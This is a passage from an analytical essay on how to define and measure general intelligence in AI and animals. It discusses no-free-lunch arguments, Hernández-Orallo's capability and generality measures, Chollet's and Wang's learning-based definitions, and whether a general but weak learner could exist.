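Part of their case rests on the no-free-lunch theorems, the best known of which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, these theorems show that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. There are eight possible strings. A program that always repeats the second digit is right on 000, 011, 100 and 111, and one that always predicts the opposite is right on the other four. Every other rule also gets four right, because each pair of opening digits has two possible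 continuations and the rule can choose only one. If all eight strings count equally, even the most sophisticated learner therefore does no better than random guessing.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, dismisses these theorems as uninteresting on the grounds that we need an intelligence that performs well only in almost all environments, not in all of them. This reason is inadequate because the theorems average over all possible problems. Nearly all of those problems have no pattern to learn, so no method can do well on almost all of them either.

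A better reply is that nobody has to count all problems equally. The world has a great deal of pattern in it, and tomorrow's weather, for example, tends to resemble today's. If 000 and 111 turn up more often than the other strings, repeating the second digit becomes the better rule. Legg and Hutter's weights also favour patterned environments, because these have short descriptions. Majumdar reasonably concludes from the theorems that no learning is general regardless of which tasks are likely.

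In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, use the theorems as part of a broader attack on AGI. They argue that evolution specialised humans for surviving in the physical world, and that we think we are general because we can't see our own blind spots. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever, isn't objectively good at chess, because it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better.

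The chess example depends on a high bar. Carlsen fails if the bar is set at the level of the best computers, just as both A and B fail every test at a bar of 96. If the bar is only a sensible, legal game, he passes along with millions of other people. His defeat shows a limit on how well humans perform, not on how many things they can do. Goldfeder and colleagues give a better example, echolocation, which bats do well and most people can't do at all.

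Their main practical argument is that a system that concentrates a finite amount of energy on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads the same amount over many. If the number of tasks is infinite, the share for each approaches zero. They also cite ecological research according to which a generalist organism has traits suited to various environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. They conclude that protein folding and laundry folding should be done by different AI systems.

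This is a good argument against a system that is both fully general and excellent at everything, but it also gives us a reason to expect a weak generalist. If a system divides 100 units of energy equally among 10 tasks, each gets 10 units, and we would expect the system to do all of them rather badly, roughly as system A does. The share falls to zero only if the number of tasks is infinite, and nobody needs a machine with infinitely many uses. Learning one skill can also help with several tasks, as reading does with law and cookery. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks have a common structure, though it can do harm when they conflict.

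The LessWrong post makes a similar point with three imaginary minds, whose social, spatial and scientific abilities are (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5). It multiplies each mind's abilities to measure its power, which gives 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500. If all three took the same effort to build, the most specialised would be the best choice. That could be a good reason not to build the (10, 10, 10) mind, but the comparison assumes that it could be built.

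The psychologist Alison Gopnik had another reason for telling Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems need different abilities and that some abilities get in each other's way. Young children are flexible and learn quickly, but their minds change so fast that they are poor at long-term planning. A trade-off like this stops anyone from being the best at both learning and planning, but most adults are passable at both.

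The dispute became public in December 2025, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the objection was that the human brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and is therefore extremely general. They reply that even if this is true, which they doubt, real people have limited time, memory and attention and can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

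Each side's standard makes it hard to compare real systems. "Enough time" could be longer than the age of the universe, so a mind that is general in Hassabis's sense could fail every task anyone gives it this century. His definition allows for a very weak general intelligence, though he was presumably not trying to defend one. LeCun's side counts possible problems, and any real system can solve only a tiny fraction of them, so a professor, a bee and Deep Blue all have a breadth of practically zero. Even for rules that turn ten yes-or-no facts into a single yes or no, there are 2^1,024 possibilities, a number with 309 digits.

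### General compared with what?

Minds can be general in a comparative sense, even though none is totally general. We call a general store general because it sells more kinds of things than a bakery does, though it doesn't sell everything and its bread may well be worse than the bakery's. Goertzel and Monroe observe that people are much smarter in three-dimensional space than they would be in seventeen dimensions, but they still find it useful to talk about systems that can carry out a wide variety of tasks.

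One system can be more general than another even if it does worse at a particular task. A slip of paper with a safe's combination on it is better at opening that safe than any physicist, but the physicist is still more general. Legg and Hutter give a more realistic example. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

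The bar also affects whether a comparison depends on how we weight the tasks. If the bar for chess is playing a sensible game, an ordinary adult who knows the rules passes every task that Deep Blue passes and many more, so the weights don't matter. If the bar is beating the world champion, the adult fails at chess, and the comparison depends on how much weight chess gets. A low bar can therefore make breadth easier to compare.

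Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal relies on the idea that one system can have a wider range than another. They want to replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it mainly by how fast it learns, but they also mention the range of tasks it can learn. They object to calling such a range "general" because they take the word to mean everything. Yet a system that could learn only chess variants, however quickly, would not be what they mean by superhuman adaptable intelligence.

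A drawback of the comparative view is that someone has to choose the tasks. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a more general intelligence as one that can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, but says there is no mature formal theory of generality and no agreed way to quantify the range. Majumdar proves that the same system can count as an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. His proof shows less than it seems to, because each distribution contains only one task, one that the system does well and one that it does badly, and nobody would call a system general after testing it on a single task.

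He also claims that arbitrarily small changes to the mix of tasks can make a system lose its generality. His theorem guarantees this loss only when a task the system fails is added and makes up more than the tolerated share of the mix. If we tolerate failure on 10% of tasks, a system that passes every original task stays general until the new task makes up more than a tenth of the mix. Only a system already at the limit could lose its generality through an arbitrarily small change.

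Testers can still manipulate the result through their choice of tasks. They can make a pocket calculator look general by testing it only on arithmetic, or a person look narrow by adding enough tests of echolocation. It helps if they choose the tasks, the bar and the correction for chance before they know which system they will test.

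## Generality as even success up to a level of difficulty

Defining generality as breadth leaves out how hard the tasks are. If generality instead means even success, a system is general when it fails only on tasks above some level of difficulty, as an ordinary calculator does.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use a small example to explain why difficulty matters. Two agents, which could be people, animals or programs, attempt six tasks of four questions each, and both get 15 of the 24 questions right. Agent P gets two or three right on every task. Agent Q gets full marks on three tasks, three out of four on another, and nothing on the remaining two. Q does well on the easy questions and badly on the hard ones because it has reached the limit of its ability, while P makes mistakes at every level of difficulty and gets every question in one subject wrong. P still seems more general if we look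 only at how much their scores vary between tasks, because this comparison ignores difficulty.

### Capability and spread

To quantify this idea, we give every task a difficulty, h, on a scale that starts at zero. ψ(h) is the agent's average success, from 0 to 1, on tasks of difficulty h. The agent characteristic curve plots ψ(h) against h. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) describes an earlier version, the "agent response curve", and points out that one agent may do worse than another at difficulty 3 but better at difficulty 7.

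Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define an agent's capability, Ψ, as the area under its curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

An agent that always succeeds up to difficulty 7 and never beyond it has a capability of 7. Unlike an average score, capability doesn't depend on how many questions there are at each difficulty. Suppose a test has 100 questions spread equally over difficulties 0 to 10, and an agent answers only those below 2 correctly. It scores 20%. If the testers replace 60 of the harder questions with easy ones, it scores 80%, but its capability is still 2.

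The next quantity, M, counts each success in proportion to its difficulty:

M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh

For a given capability, M is smallest when the successes fill the easy end of the scale without gaps. An agent that succeeds at everything up to difficulty c, and nothing harder, has Ψ = c and M = c²/2, so 2M equals Ψ². Any other curve with the same area has a larger M. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use the excess to define spread, S, and define generality as its reciprocal:

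S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality = 1/S

Suppose an agent faces four equally common subjects and, in each, succeeds up to a certain difficulty, its breaking point, and fails beyond it. If its breaking points are 2, 2, 6 and 6, its capability is their mean, 4, and its spread is their standard deviation, 2. If all four were 4, its capability would still be 4 but its spread would be zero. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that spread equals a standard deviation for curves that follow a normal distribution, and the same algebra works for any curve that never rises.

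### Four agents

Suppose four agents attempt tasks rated from 0 to 10 in difficulty. The beginner succeeds at every task rated up to 2 and at none above that. A second agent succeeds 60% of the time at every difficulty, and a third succeeds 20% of the time at every difficulty. The specialist succeeds only on tasks rated 8 to 10.

| Agent | Capability Ψ | M | Spread S | Generality 1/S | Normalised generality |
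|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 2 | 2 | 0 | Infinite | +1 |
| 60% agent | 6 | 30 | 4.9 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 20% agent | 2 | 10 | 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Specialist | 2 | 18 | 5.7 | 0.18 | −1 |

The beginner is the most general of the four, although it is only a third as capable as the 60% agent. It is as capable as the 20% agent and the specialist, and differs from them only in which tasks it can do.

The 60% agent has a lower 1/S than the 20% agent, which seems wrong because difficulty doesn't affect how well either performs. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore also calculate a normalised generality that accounts for the agent's capability and the top of the difficulty scale. It is +1 for an agent that succeeds at everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond, 0 for one that does equally well at every difficulty, and −1 for one that succeeds only on the hardest tasks. They call agents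 with negative scores "abstruse".

An agent can become stronger without becoming more or less general. If all its breaking points rise by the same amount, its capability rises by that amount and its spread stays the same. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), a set of working notes on the measure, plots two agents with capabilities of about 10.5 and 14.5 and the same spread of 0.25. An agent can therefore be general in this sense and still be weak.

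If two agents are perfectly general on the same difficulty scale, the more capable one can do everything the other can, so it dominates the other in Vafa and colleagues' sense. When agents are less general, the more capable one may fail at some tasks the other can do.

### The cost of doing hard things

Goldfeder and colleagues argued that a system with finite energy should specialise. A calculation in Hernández-Orallo's notes supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose each task requires effort equal to its difficulty, all difficulties are equally likely, and an agent can already do every task up to difficulty 10. Extending this to 11 on all tasks takes 10.5 units of effort and adds 1 to the agent's capability. If the agent puts the same effort into only a tenth of the tasks, it can reach difficulty 17.6 on those, but this adds only 0.76 to its capability.

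Specialising is worse here because it puts effort into very hard tasks while easier ones remain undone. The result would change if the chosen tenth of tasks came up much more often than the others, or if learning one hard task made similar ones easier to learn. Hernández-Orallo agrees that frequency matters. He expects generality to benefit an animal that can't predict which tasks it will face, and specialisation to benefit one that meets the same few repeatedly.

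The notes also describe a simulation of 200 individuals who succeed or fail at random on 200 tasks. At first, capability and generality were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.01. The correlation rose to 0.08 when only individuals with at least 50% of the maximum capability survived, to 0.39 when only those who used less than twice the minimum effort for their capability survived, and to 0.62 when survival required both.

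This may partly explain why generality and strength seem to go together. Animals have presumably evolved under pressure both to succeed and to save energy, and the simulation shows that these pressures can produce a correlation between two properties that started out separate. Engineers who are less concerned with saving energy could build systems that don't follow this pattern.

### Mazes, letters, rats and flowers

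Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measure to people, other animals and AI systems. In these results, a correlation near zero means that stronger subjects were neither more nor less general than weaker ones.

| Tasks | Subjects | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
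| Object recognition | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying flowers, difficulty from similar flowers | 419 programs | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Classifying flowers, difficulty from a decision tree | 419 programs | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Atari games, difficulty from a human's scores | 23 AI systems | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Atari games, difficulty from rankings | 23 AI systems, 1 human reference | 0.83 | −0.17 |
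| Other video games | 23 AI systems | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical problems | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate test battery | Humans, chimpanzees, orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |

In the maze test, people had to find a route through each of 23 mazes that collected as many yellow dots as possible. The researchers estimated each maze's difficulty from features such as size, the density of dots and the number of steps. About 13% of the participants were abstruse. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that these people may have used strategies that suit only some mazes, such as always heading for the nearest reward or staying near the middle.

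The correlation of 0.03 is the paper's best evidence that generality and capability can vary independently across a population, because the sample is large and the mazes' difficulties don't come from the participants' own results. However, twenty-three mazes give only a rough estimate of one person's generality, and this noise pulls correlations towards zero. The result also concerns evenness only across mazes, and a person who solves only easy mazes may be excellent at everything else.

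Letter series are puzzles such as "a, c, e, g, ?", where the next letter is i. The researchers used 35 of them. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns had high capabilities, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that fitted their method and failed on simple ones that didn't. One human participant had a lower capability than one of these programs but a higher generality. This is a real example of a weaker but more general agent, though only within one kind of puzzle.

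Some very crude programs gave the same letter every time, and all except one had low capability and low generality, as we would hope. The one that always answered "a" looked more general because "a" happened to be the answer to a few easy series. Like the guesser on multiple-choice tests, it had no skill at the task.

Machines are sometimes more general than people. In another test, people and simple programs learned by trial and error which actions brought rewards. Over 140 trials, the two groups had similar capabilities, but the programs were more general.

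Object recognition gave a very different result from the mazes. Subjects saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. Data from 1,472 people, five macaques and six neural networks formed eight groups. More capable groups were nearly always more general, with a correlation of 0.92, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the experiment itself may have caused this correlation. The range of difficulties was small, so the strongest groups did well across most of it and their success dropped steeply only at the end, which the measure counts as high generality. The results were also averages over groups of very different sizes.

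The rats had to tell a new odour from those they had already smelled, with up to 72 odours in a session. Researchers usually score this task by counting correct answers in a row from the start, as if a rat remembered perfectly up to some limit and then failed. But for most of the rats, success declined only slightly as the number of odours grew. This low generality is evidence against a fixed memory capacity, at least for this task.

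In the flower test, 419 programs sorted 150 irises into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. The researchers first treated a flower as difficult if many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to other species. By that measure, the more capable programs tended to be less general. When the researchers instead measured difficulty by how many steps a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the correlation between capability and generality was slightly positive for the same programs and flowers.

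The video game and orangutan results are harder to interpret because difficulty was measured by how other agents performed. If a hard game is one that most systems play badly, most systems will do better on easy games more or less by definition, and the average generality will be high. The samples of AI systems are also small. With 23 systems, a measured correlation of 0.02 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.4.

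Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also studied the 2005 and 2015 computer chess championships, but their figures are inconsistent. In their summary, they report an average generality of 0.73 for the 2005 programs and 0.41 for the 2015 programs, but they state in the caption to their chart that the 2015 average was higher.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

If strong agents were usually less general than weak ones, weak generalists would not be unusual. Charles Spearman's law of diminishing returns suggests a similar pattern, though it concerns groups of people. According to Hernández-Orallo's notes, Spearman divided people into normal-ability and low-ability groups. The average correlation between their test scores was 0.47 in the normal group and 0.78 in the low group. Squaring these correlations shows that one test predicted about 22% of the variation in another in the normal group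 and about 61% in the low group.

Spearman compared mental ability to energy, in that the more someone has, the less they gain from having more. Later psychologists proposed that a deficit in a central mental process limits everything that depends on it, so people with such a deficit do about equally badly at everything. Without that deficit, people's performance can vary more from subject to subject.

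Another explanation is that the tests were too easy for the more able group. Suppose everyone is perfectly even and the tests go up to difficulty 5. People with capabilities of 2, 3 and 4 get different scores, and those who score higher on one test also score higher on the others. People with capabilities of 6, 7 and 8 all get full marks, so their scores can't correlate. Hernández-Orallo describes an experiment by Fogarty and Stankov in which the more able group worked on harder problems and the less able group on easier ones. The law no longer held, and the more able group had the higher correlations.

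We can restate the law for individuals as the claim that generality falls as capability rises. Generality clearly fell only in the flower test with difficulties from similar flowers. Elsewhere the correlations between capability and generality were small, positive or both. Among the 48 people who did the letter series, the correlation was 0.36. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that their results don't support the restated law.

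This doesn't refute Spearman's law, which is about how strongly scores correlate within a group, not how even each member's scores are. In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) asks instead whether the AI methods that perform best are also the most general. For the video games in the 2021 paper, capability barely predicted generality, but the samples are too small to rule out a moderate positive or negative relationship.

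### A perfect score for doing almost nothing

The beginner is perfectly general with a capability of 2, and would still be with a capability of 0.001. A rock gets the same generality score from the formula, because it never succeeds, so Ψ, M and S are all zero and 1/S is infinite, though its normalised generality would be undefined. As with breadth, we need to require some minimum ability before calling anything general.

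Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat generality and capability as the main numbers that summarise an agent's curve, and they don't claim that generality can replace capability. They also say that their measure doesn't replace the usual idea of general intelligence as a broad mental capacity. This is a good answer to the objection that the beginner isn't intelligent, but it also limits what the beginner's perfect score can prove. The measure was designed to separate generality from capability, so it shows that the separation is coherent but can't show that everyone who says "general intelligence" means evenness.

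Less obviously, 1/S often overstates the generality of weak agents. Suppose one agent has breaking points of 10 and 14 in two subjects, and another has breaking points of 0 and 4. Both have a spread of 2 and so the same generality, but the weaker agent can do nothing in one of the subjects. It helps to compare each agent's spread with that of a flat curve of the same capability. On a scale up to 20, the flat curve has a spread of about 9.8 for the stronger agent and 6 for the weaker one, so the stronger agent is more even relative to what its capability allows.

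Generality can instead be defined to include strength. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should evaluate language models by their generality rather than their "intelligence", a word with no stable definition. They think testing for intelligence usually means assuming a fixed set of important tasks or a single hidden capacity behind success, while testing for generality requires neither assumption. They first define a model's generality as its expected performance over all the tasks in its environment. By this measure, if tasks are equally common at every difficulty, the 60% agent is three times as general as the beginner, the 20% agent or the specialist. A weak generalist would be impossible by definition, because poor overall performance would mean low generality.

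Dhar and colleagues reject the average as a sufficient measure because two models can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They argue that we shouldn't treat such models as equivalent, and therefore adopt the agent characteristic curve and 1/S. Their argument is a good reason to look at the shape of the curve, but it conflicts with their own definition of generality as an average.

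Their formula for spread is also different from the one they credit to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. It measures how far an agent's successes lie from their own average difficulty, not from the easy end of the scale:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)²·ψ(h) dh, where h̄ is the average difficulty of the successes

The beginner succeeds at difficulties from 0 to 2 and the specialist at difficulties from 8 to 10. Both ranges are two units wide, so both agents have a spread of about 0.8 and count as equally general. An agent that succeeds at everything from 0 to 10 has a spread of about 9.1, so by the 2025 formula it is much less general than the beginner. The formula measures how narrow a band of difficulty the successes occupy, so it can't replace the original.

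### Who decides what is difficult

If the difficulty scale were reversed, the beginner and the specialist would swap roles. Testers can unintentionally do something similar when they judge a machine by what humans find difficult. Many people find long division harder than recognising a friend's face, but for a calculator with no camera, long division is the easier task. On a human scale, the calculator therefore looks like a specialist in hard tasks.

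Difficulty can also be derived from a population of AI systems, but then the result depends on which systems are in the population. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that many copies of one unusual specialist could make the other agents look unusual. They prefer to derive difficulty from the tasks themselves, such as from the number of things to remember or the amount of distortion in a picture. They also recommend including tasks so easy that every agent succeeds and tasks so hard that every agent fails.

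The flower test shows that even this leaves choices. The choice of scale also matters, since switching to a logarithmic scale changes the area under the curve. An agent that succeeds at every task up to some level of difficulty and fails at every task beyond it stays perfectly general however we stretch the scale, as long as the tasks stay in the same order. For any other agent, stretching the scale can change both capability and generality.

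Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think a universal measure of difficulty may be possible. For the letter series they used one candidate, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin devised. For each program that solves a problem, we add its length in bits to the logarithm of the number of steps it takes. The smallest total is the problem's difficulty, so a problem is hard if every program that solves it is long, slow or both. This purely computational scale fitted the human results fairly well, with an average normalised generality of 0.45 among the people.

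The result depends on the choice of computer, as it does with Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. The effect is smaller here, because changing the computer shifts a task's difficulty by at most a fixed number of bits instead of multiplying its weight. But Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the choice matters more for agents with very limited capability. In an earlier letter-series test, the average human capability was about 10, so a shift of twenty bits would be twice that capability. The measure is therefore least dependable for weak agents, including weak generalists.

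### Missing subjects and stored answers

An agent's curve covers only the tasks that the testers included. A program that could solve every letter series up to difficulty 10 but no mazes would be perfectly general on a test of letter series, and no calculation on those results could show that it can't solve mazes. Hernández-Orallo says that AI systems can be general within a test while being highly specialised for it.

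In theory, his answer is for testers to choose a difficulty, pick a solution at random from all those of that difficulty, and then create a task that it solves. This prevents one familiar kind of solution from dominating the test. In practice, nearly every experiment in the 2021 paper used one kind of task or a family of similar ones, such as video games. The experiments test whether evenness and capability can vary separately within a domain, which is a much narrower claim than saying a machine could be weak at everything people do.

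Dhar and colleagues distinguish two sources of error in a test of many tasks: too few questions on each task, and too few tasks. More questions of the same kind reduce only the first. For example, adding a thousand mazes would give a more precise measure of how well the system solves mazes, but no information about its cookery. Their calculation assumes that testers draw tasks at random from everything the system will face, whereas people who build tests usually choose tasks that are interesting and easy to mark.

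Even if a test covers every subject, a weak system could pass its easy part with a list of stored answers. Hernández-Orallo estimates the list's length by taking a task's difficulty to be the length of its shortest solution in bits. There are 2^h possible solutions of length h, so storing every solution up to a capability of Ψ takes (Ψ − 1) × 2^(Ψ+1) + 2 bits.

| Capability | Storage needed |
|---|---|
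| 2 | 10 bits |
| 10 | About 2.3 kilobytes |
| 30 | About 7.8 gigabytes |
| 50 | About 14 million gigabytes |

These figures are for solutions that have nothing in common, and they leave out the machinery for recognising which solution a task needs. Still, at the bottom of the scale a list of solutions takes little storage, so a weak system can be perfectly even without working anything out. By a capability of 50, the list is far too long for any ordinary computer to store, and a system would have to work out most of its solutions when it needs them.

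## Generality as the ability to learn new domains

A system that looks up stored answers can perform very well without being able to learn anything. Torres Montoya (2018), in *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence*, imagines two systems that face the same environments. One recognises each environment and retrieves the best solution, which its makers worked out beforehand. The other has no stored solutions, so it generates candidates, tries them and compares the results. The first performs better, but Torres Montoya calls only the second intelligent.

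If "general" means able to learn in a wide range of domains, a system's present skill only reflects what it has learned so far. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes several definitions that emphasize learning. Roger Schank's is "Intelligence means getting better over time", and Peter Voss writes that AGI requires a system that can acquire an extremely wide range of knowledge and skills through self-directed learning. A machine could meet Voss's standard when it is first switched on, before it has learned to do anything useful.

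### Chollet: skill for the information spent

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning.

Chollet wants to discount skill that comes from built-in knowledge or huge amounts of training data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Nobody is born knowing the rules of chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and we can safely infer a more general ability. To infer the same about a machine, we would first have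 to know where its skill came from.

With slightly simplified notation, Chollet's formula is:

Intelligence = average over all T in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | One task |
| θ | The level of skill that counts as good enough on that task |
| ω | The value we place on reaching that level |
| C | A course of training that gets the system to that level |
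| p(C) | The probability of that course of training |
| GD | Generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1: the share of the shortest adequate solution that is still missing, given the system's initial state and the simplest program that does perfectly in training |
| P | Priors, from 0 to 1: the share of the solution that the system's initial state already provides |
| E | Experience: the relevant new information the system receives, relative to the length of the solution |

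Suppose two systems always learn a card game to the same standard, and that ω × θ is 1. The generalisation difficulty is 0.6, and both systems have priors of 0.1. The quick learner needs experience of 0.5, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The slow learner needs 1.1, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. Experience can exceed 1 because a slow learner may need the same information several times. A program with the complete solution built in scores zero however well it plays, because it has nothing left to work out.

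In this formula, a system gets credit for its final skill but not its initial skill. Chollet says we can't meaningfully compare the efficiency of systems that end up with vastly different skills, so a comparison needs a fixed threshold that all of them can reach. To compare a machine with humans, he would ask how efficiently it reaches the level of a human expert. A learner that never gets beyond a child's level has no tasks in its scope at that threshold, but it might have thousands at a lower one. The choice of threshold therefore matters for learning capacity, as it did for breadth.

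Chollet also thinks general intelligence comes in degrees and is always relative to some scope of tasks. For humans, that scope is wide but still a tiny part of all possible tasks.

### Wang: adapting without enough knowledge or time

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang (2019) defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system has finite memory and processing power, new tasks can arrive at any moment, and it can't refuse a task because the content is unfamiliar. It usually lacks either a perfect procedure for the problem or the time to carry one out. Wang considers the opposite of intelligence to be a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct or a program's ability to sort names.

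Wang uses "adaptation" to mean the attempt to adapt, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose a delivery robot has learned that a bridge is the quickest way across town, and one morning the bridge is closed. The robot does badly that day, but choosing the bridge was still adaptive because it made sense given the robot's past experience. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) also reads Wang as describing an effort that may not succeed.

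Wang's definition allows for a weak generalist, and he has tried to build a system that starts out as one. His reasoning program, NARS, begins with very little problem-solving skill and has to acquire it from experience. He advises people not to use NARS for an application if they already have an efficient design for it.

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), replying to Wang in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggest giving success at tasks a slightly larger role. That seems right, because a system that keeps adjusting but never gets better is hard to call intelligent. Wang's own account can include success. He says that neither instinct nor intelligence works in a completely unpredictable world, but that intelligence should work better than instinct in a world that changes fairly slowly. If a system adjusted for years in such a world and did no better than a fixed program, we would have good reason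 to doubt that it was adapting at all.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, builds on Wang's idea. He calls one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. Adaptation in this sense doesn't require human ability, but he reserves the term AGI for a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist.

### Knowing little and learning slowly

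A low score can mean that a learner has only just started, that it learns slowly, or that it has reached its limit. Here are four imaginary learners taking the same test every week:

| Learner | Score at the start | Gain per week | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0 | 5 | 90 |
| Slow learner | 0 | 0.5 | 90 |
| Early stopper | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Fixed program | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The first test doesn't distinguish the newcomer from the slow learner or the early stopper, and the fixed program scores highest on it. After four weeks, the slow learner has 2 points, while the newcomer and the early stopper both have 20. After eighteen weeks, the newcomer has 90 and the early stopper still has 20. The slow learner takes almost three and a half years to reach 90.

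Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, uses S(t) for a system's problem-solving ability at a given time and S′(t) for its rate of change. He thinks S(t) is better called skill and that S′(t) is closer to what people mean by intelligence. He therefore recommends dynamic testing, which measures how quickly scores rise. This would identify a slow learner within a few weeks, but it wouldn't identify a system that stops improving early until its scores levelled off. We therefore also need to know how far a system can get, which Chollet calls its "potential".

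Wang explains why people so often treat skill as intelligence. IQ was originally a child's mental age divided by their actual age, multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. This ratio is roughly the child's average rate of learning since birth, and it works for people because they all start with similar abilities. A computer program may have scored just as well on the day it was installed, so the same calculation would not measure its learning.

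An infant is like the newcomer. She can't add, read or find her way to the shops, and a pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic. Ten years later, she may do all of these things and play chess. Reading is an especially good example of learning a new domain, because writing is only about five thousand years old and evolution has had little time to prepare us for it. She scored poorly as an infant because she knew little, not because she had a weak capacity to learn.

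However, infants grow as well as learn. A three-month-old can't be taught algebra, so part of her later ability depends on brain development that hasn't happened yet. If we count everything she could grow into as a present capacity, we would also have to call a fertilised egg generally intelligent. A clearer example is an adult who moves to a country where she can't speak the language or read the script. For the first few months, a local six-year-old will do better than her at almost anything that involves words, but she can still learn as well as she could at home.

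The infant and the slow learner both perform far below a typical adult, so both count as weak generalists if they can learn a wide enough range of things. But only the slow learner has a weak capacity to learn. A general machine that reliably stays weak would have to learn slowly or stop learning early, because one that has only just started learning will soon improve.

### Taking away the special abilities

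The inborn mechanisms that people have for things like walking and reading faces are the basis of an argument that a mind could be weaker than ours and still general:

1. Humans are the only clear example of a mind that can learn a huge variety of subjects for which instinct didn't prepare it.
2. Evolution also gave humans these special abilities, which contribute to how well they perform.
3. Another mind could have whatever makes humans general without these special abilities.
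4. So a general mind could perform worse than humans do.

Such a mind might have none of the abilities that evolution gave humans, so it needn't resemble a person with a disability. Someone who can't see or walk still has nearly all the others.

The first premise supports the argument less than it seems to. If apes also count as general, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest, we don't need the argument. If they don't, humans are the only example, and one example can't show whether generality can be separated from human performance.

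There is good evidence that humans have special abilities. Chollet divides what people are born with into reflexes, such as a baby's grasp, assumptions that guide learning, and some basic knowledge of the world. This knowledge includes the ideas that objects don't suddenly vanish and that some things act on purpose, along with a sense of small numbers and of space. He adds that other primates share much of it. Special abilities can therefore exist without human generality. But the argument requires generality without the special abilities, and no known animal is an example of that.

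The hardest question is whether the special abilities can be removed without losing generality. Chollet gives a strong reason to doubt that they can. He argues that innate assumptions are the source of our ability to generalise, not a limit on it. He relies on the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that a general mind needs at least some built-in assumptions.

Some abilities that look specialised also help with abstract problems. Chollet mentions the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of points on a map. With few points, people quickly find a nearly optimal route by eye. But when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Similarly, people are excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and practically unable to do it in four. They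 seem to solve these problems with abilities that evolved for finding their way around. A mind without those abilities might be slower and unable to solve some kinds of problem at all.

People can lack a major ability and still be general. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox as a baby and became the Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge in 1711. So sight can't be essential to generality, though Saunderson still had touch, hearing and a sense of space.

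The answer probably depends on what we take away. A mind without the grasp reflex would be just as general. One without a special ability to recognise faces would be worse at dealing with people but could still learn physics. One that didn't start with the idea that objects persist would have to learn this from experience, and Chollet expects a system without such knowledge to be at a critical disadvantage in learning human tasks. One with no assumptions about how to learn would learn nothing. A weak generalist is most plausible between these extremes, with enough assumptions to learn many subjects but fewer than we have, so that it learns them slowly. The argument therefore works if premise 3 is about some of our special abilities, but not if it is about all of them.

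### Whether a weak generalist would stay weak

A critic could accept all this and still say that a general learner can acquire the abilities it lacks. Most humans learn long division without having an instinct for it, and a machine with no instinct for faces could presumably learn to recognise them. If it can learn anything, it can become good at everything, so its weakness would be temporary.

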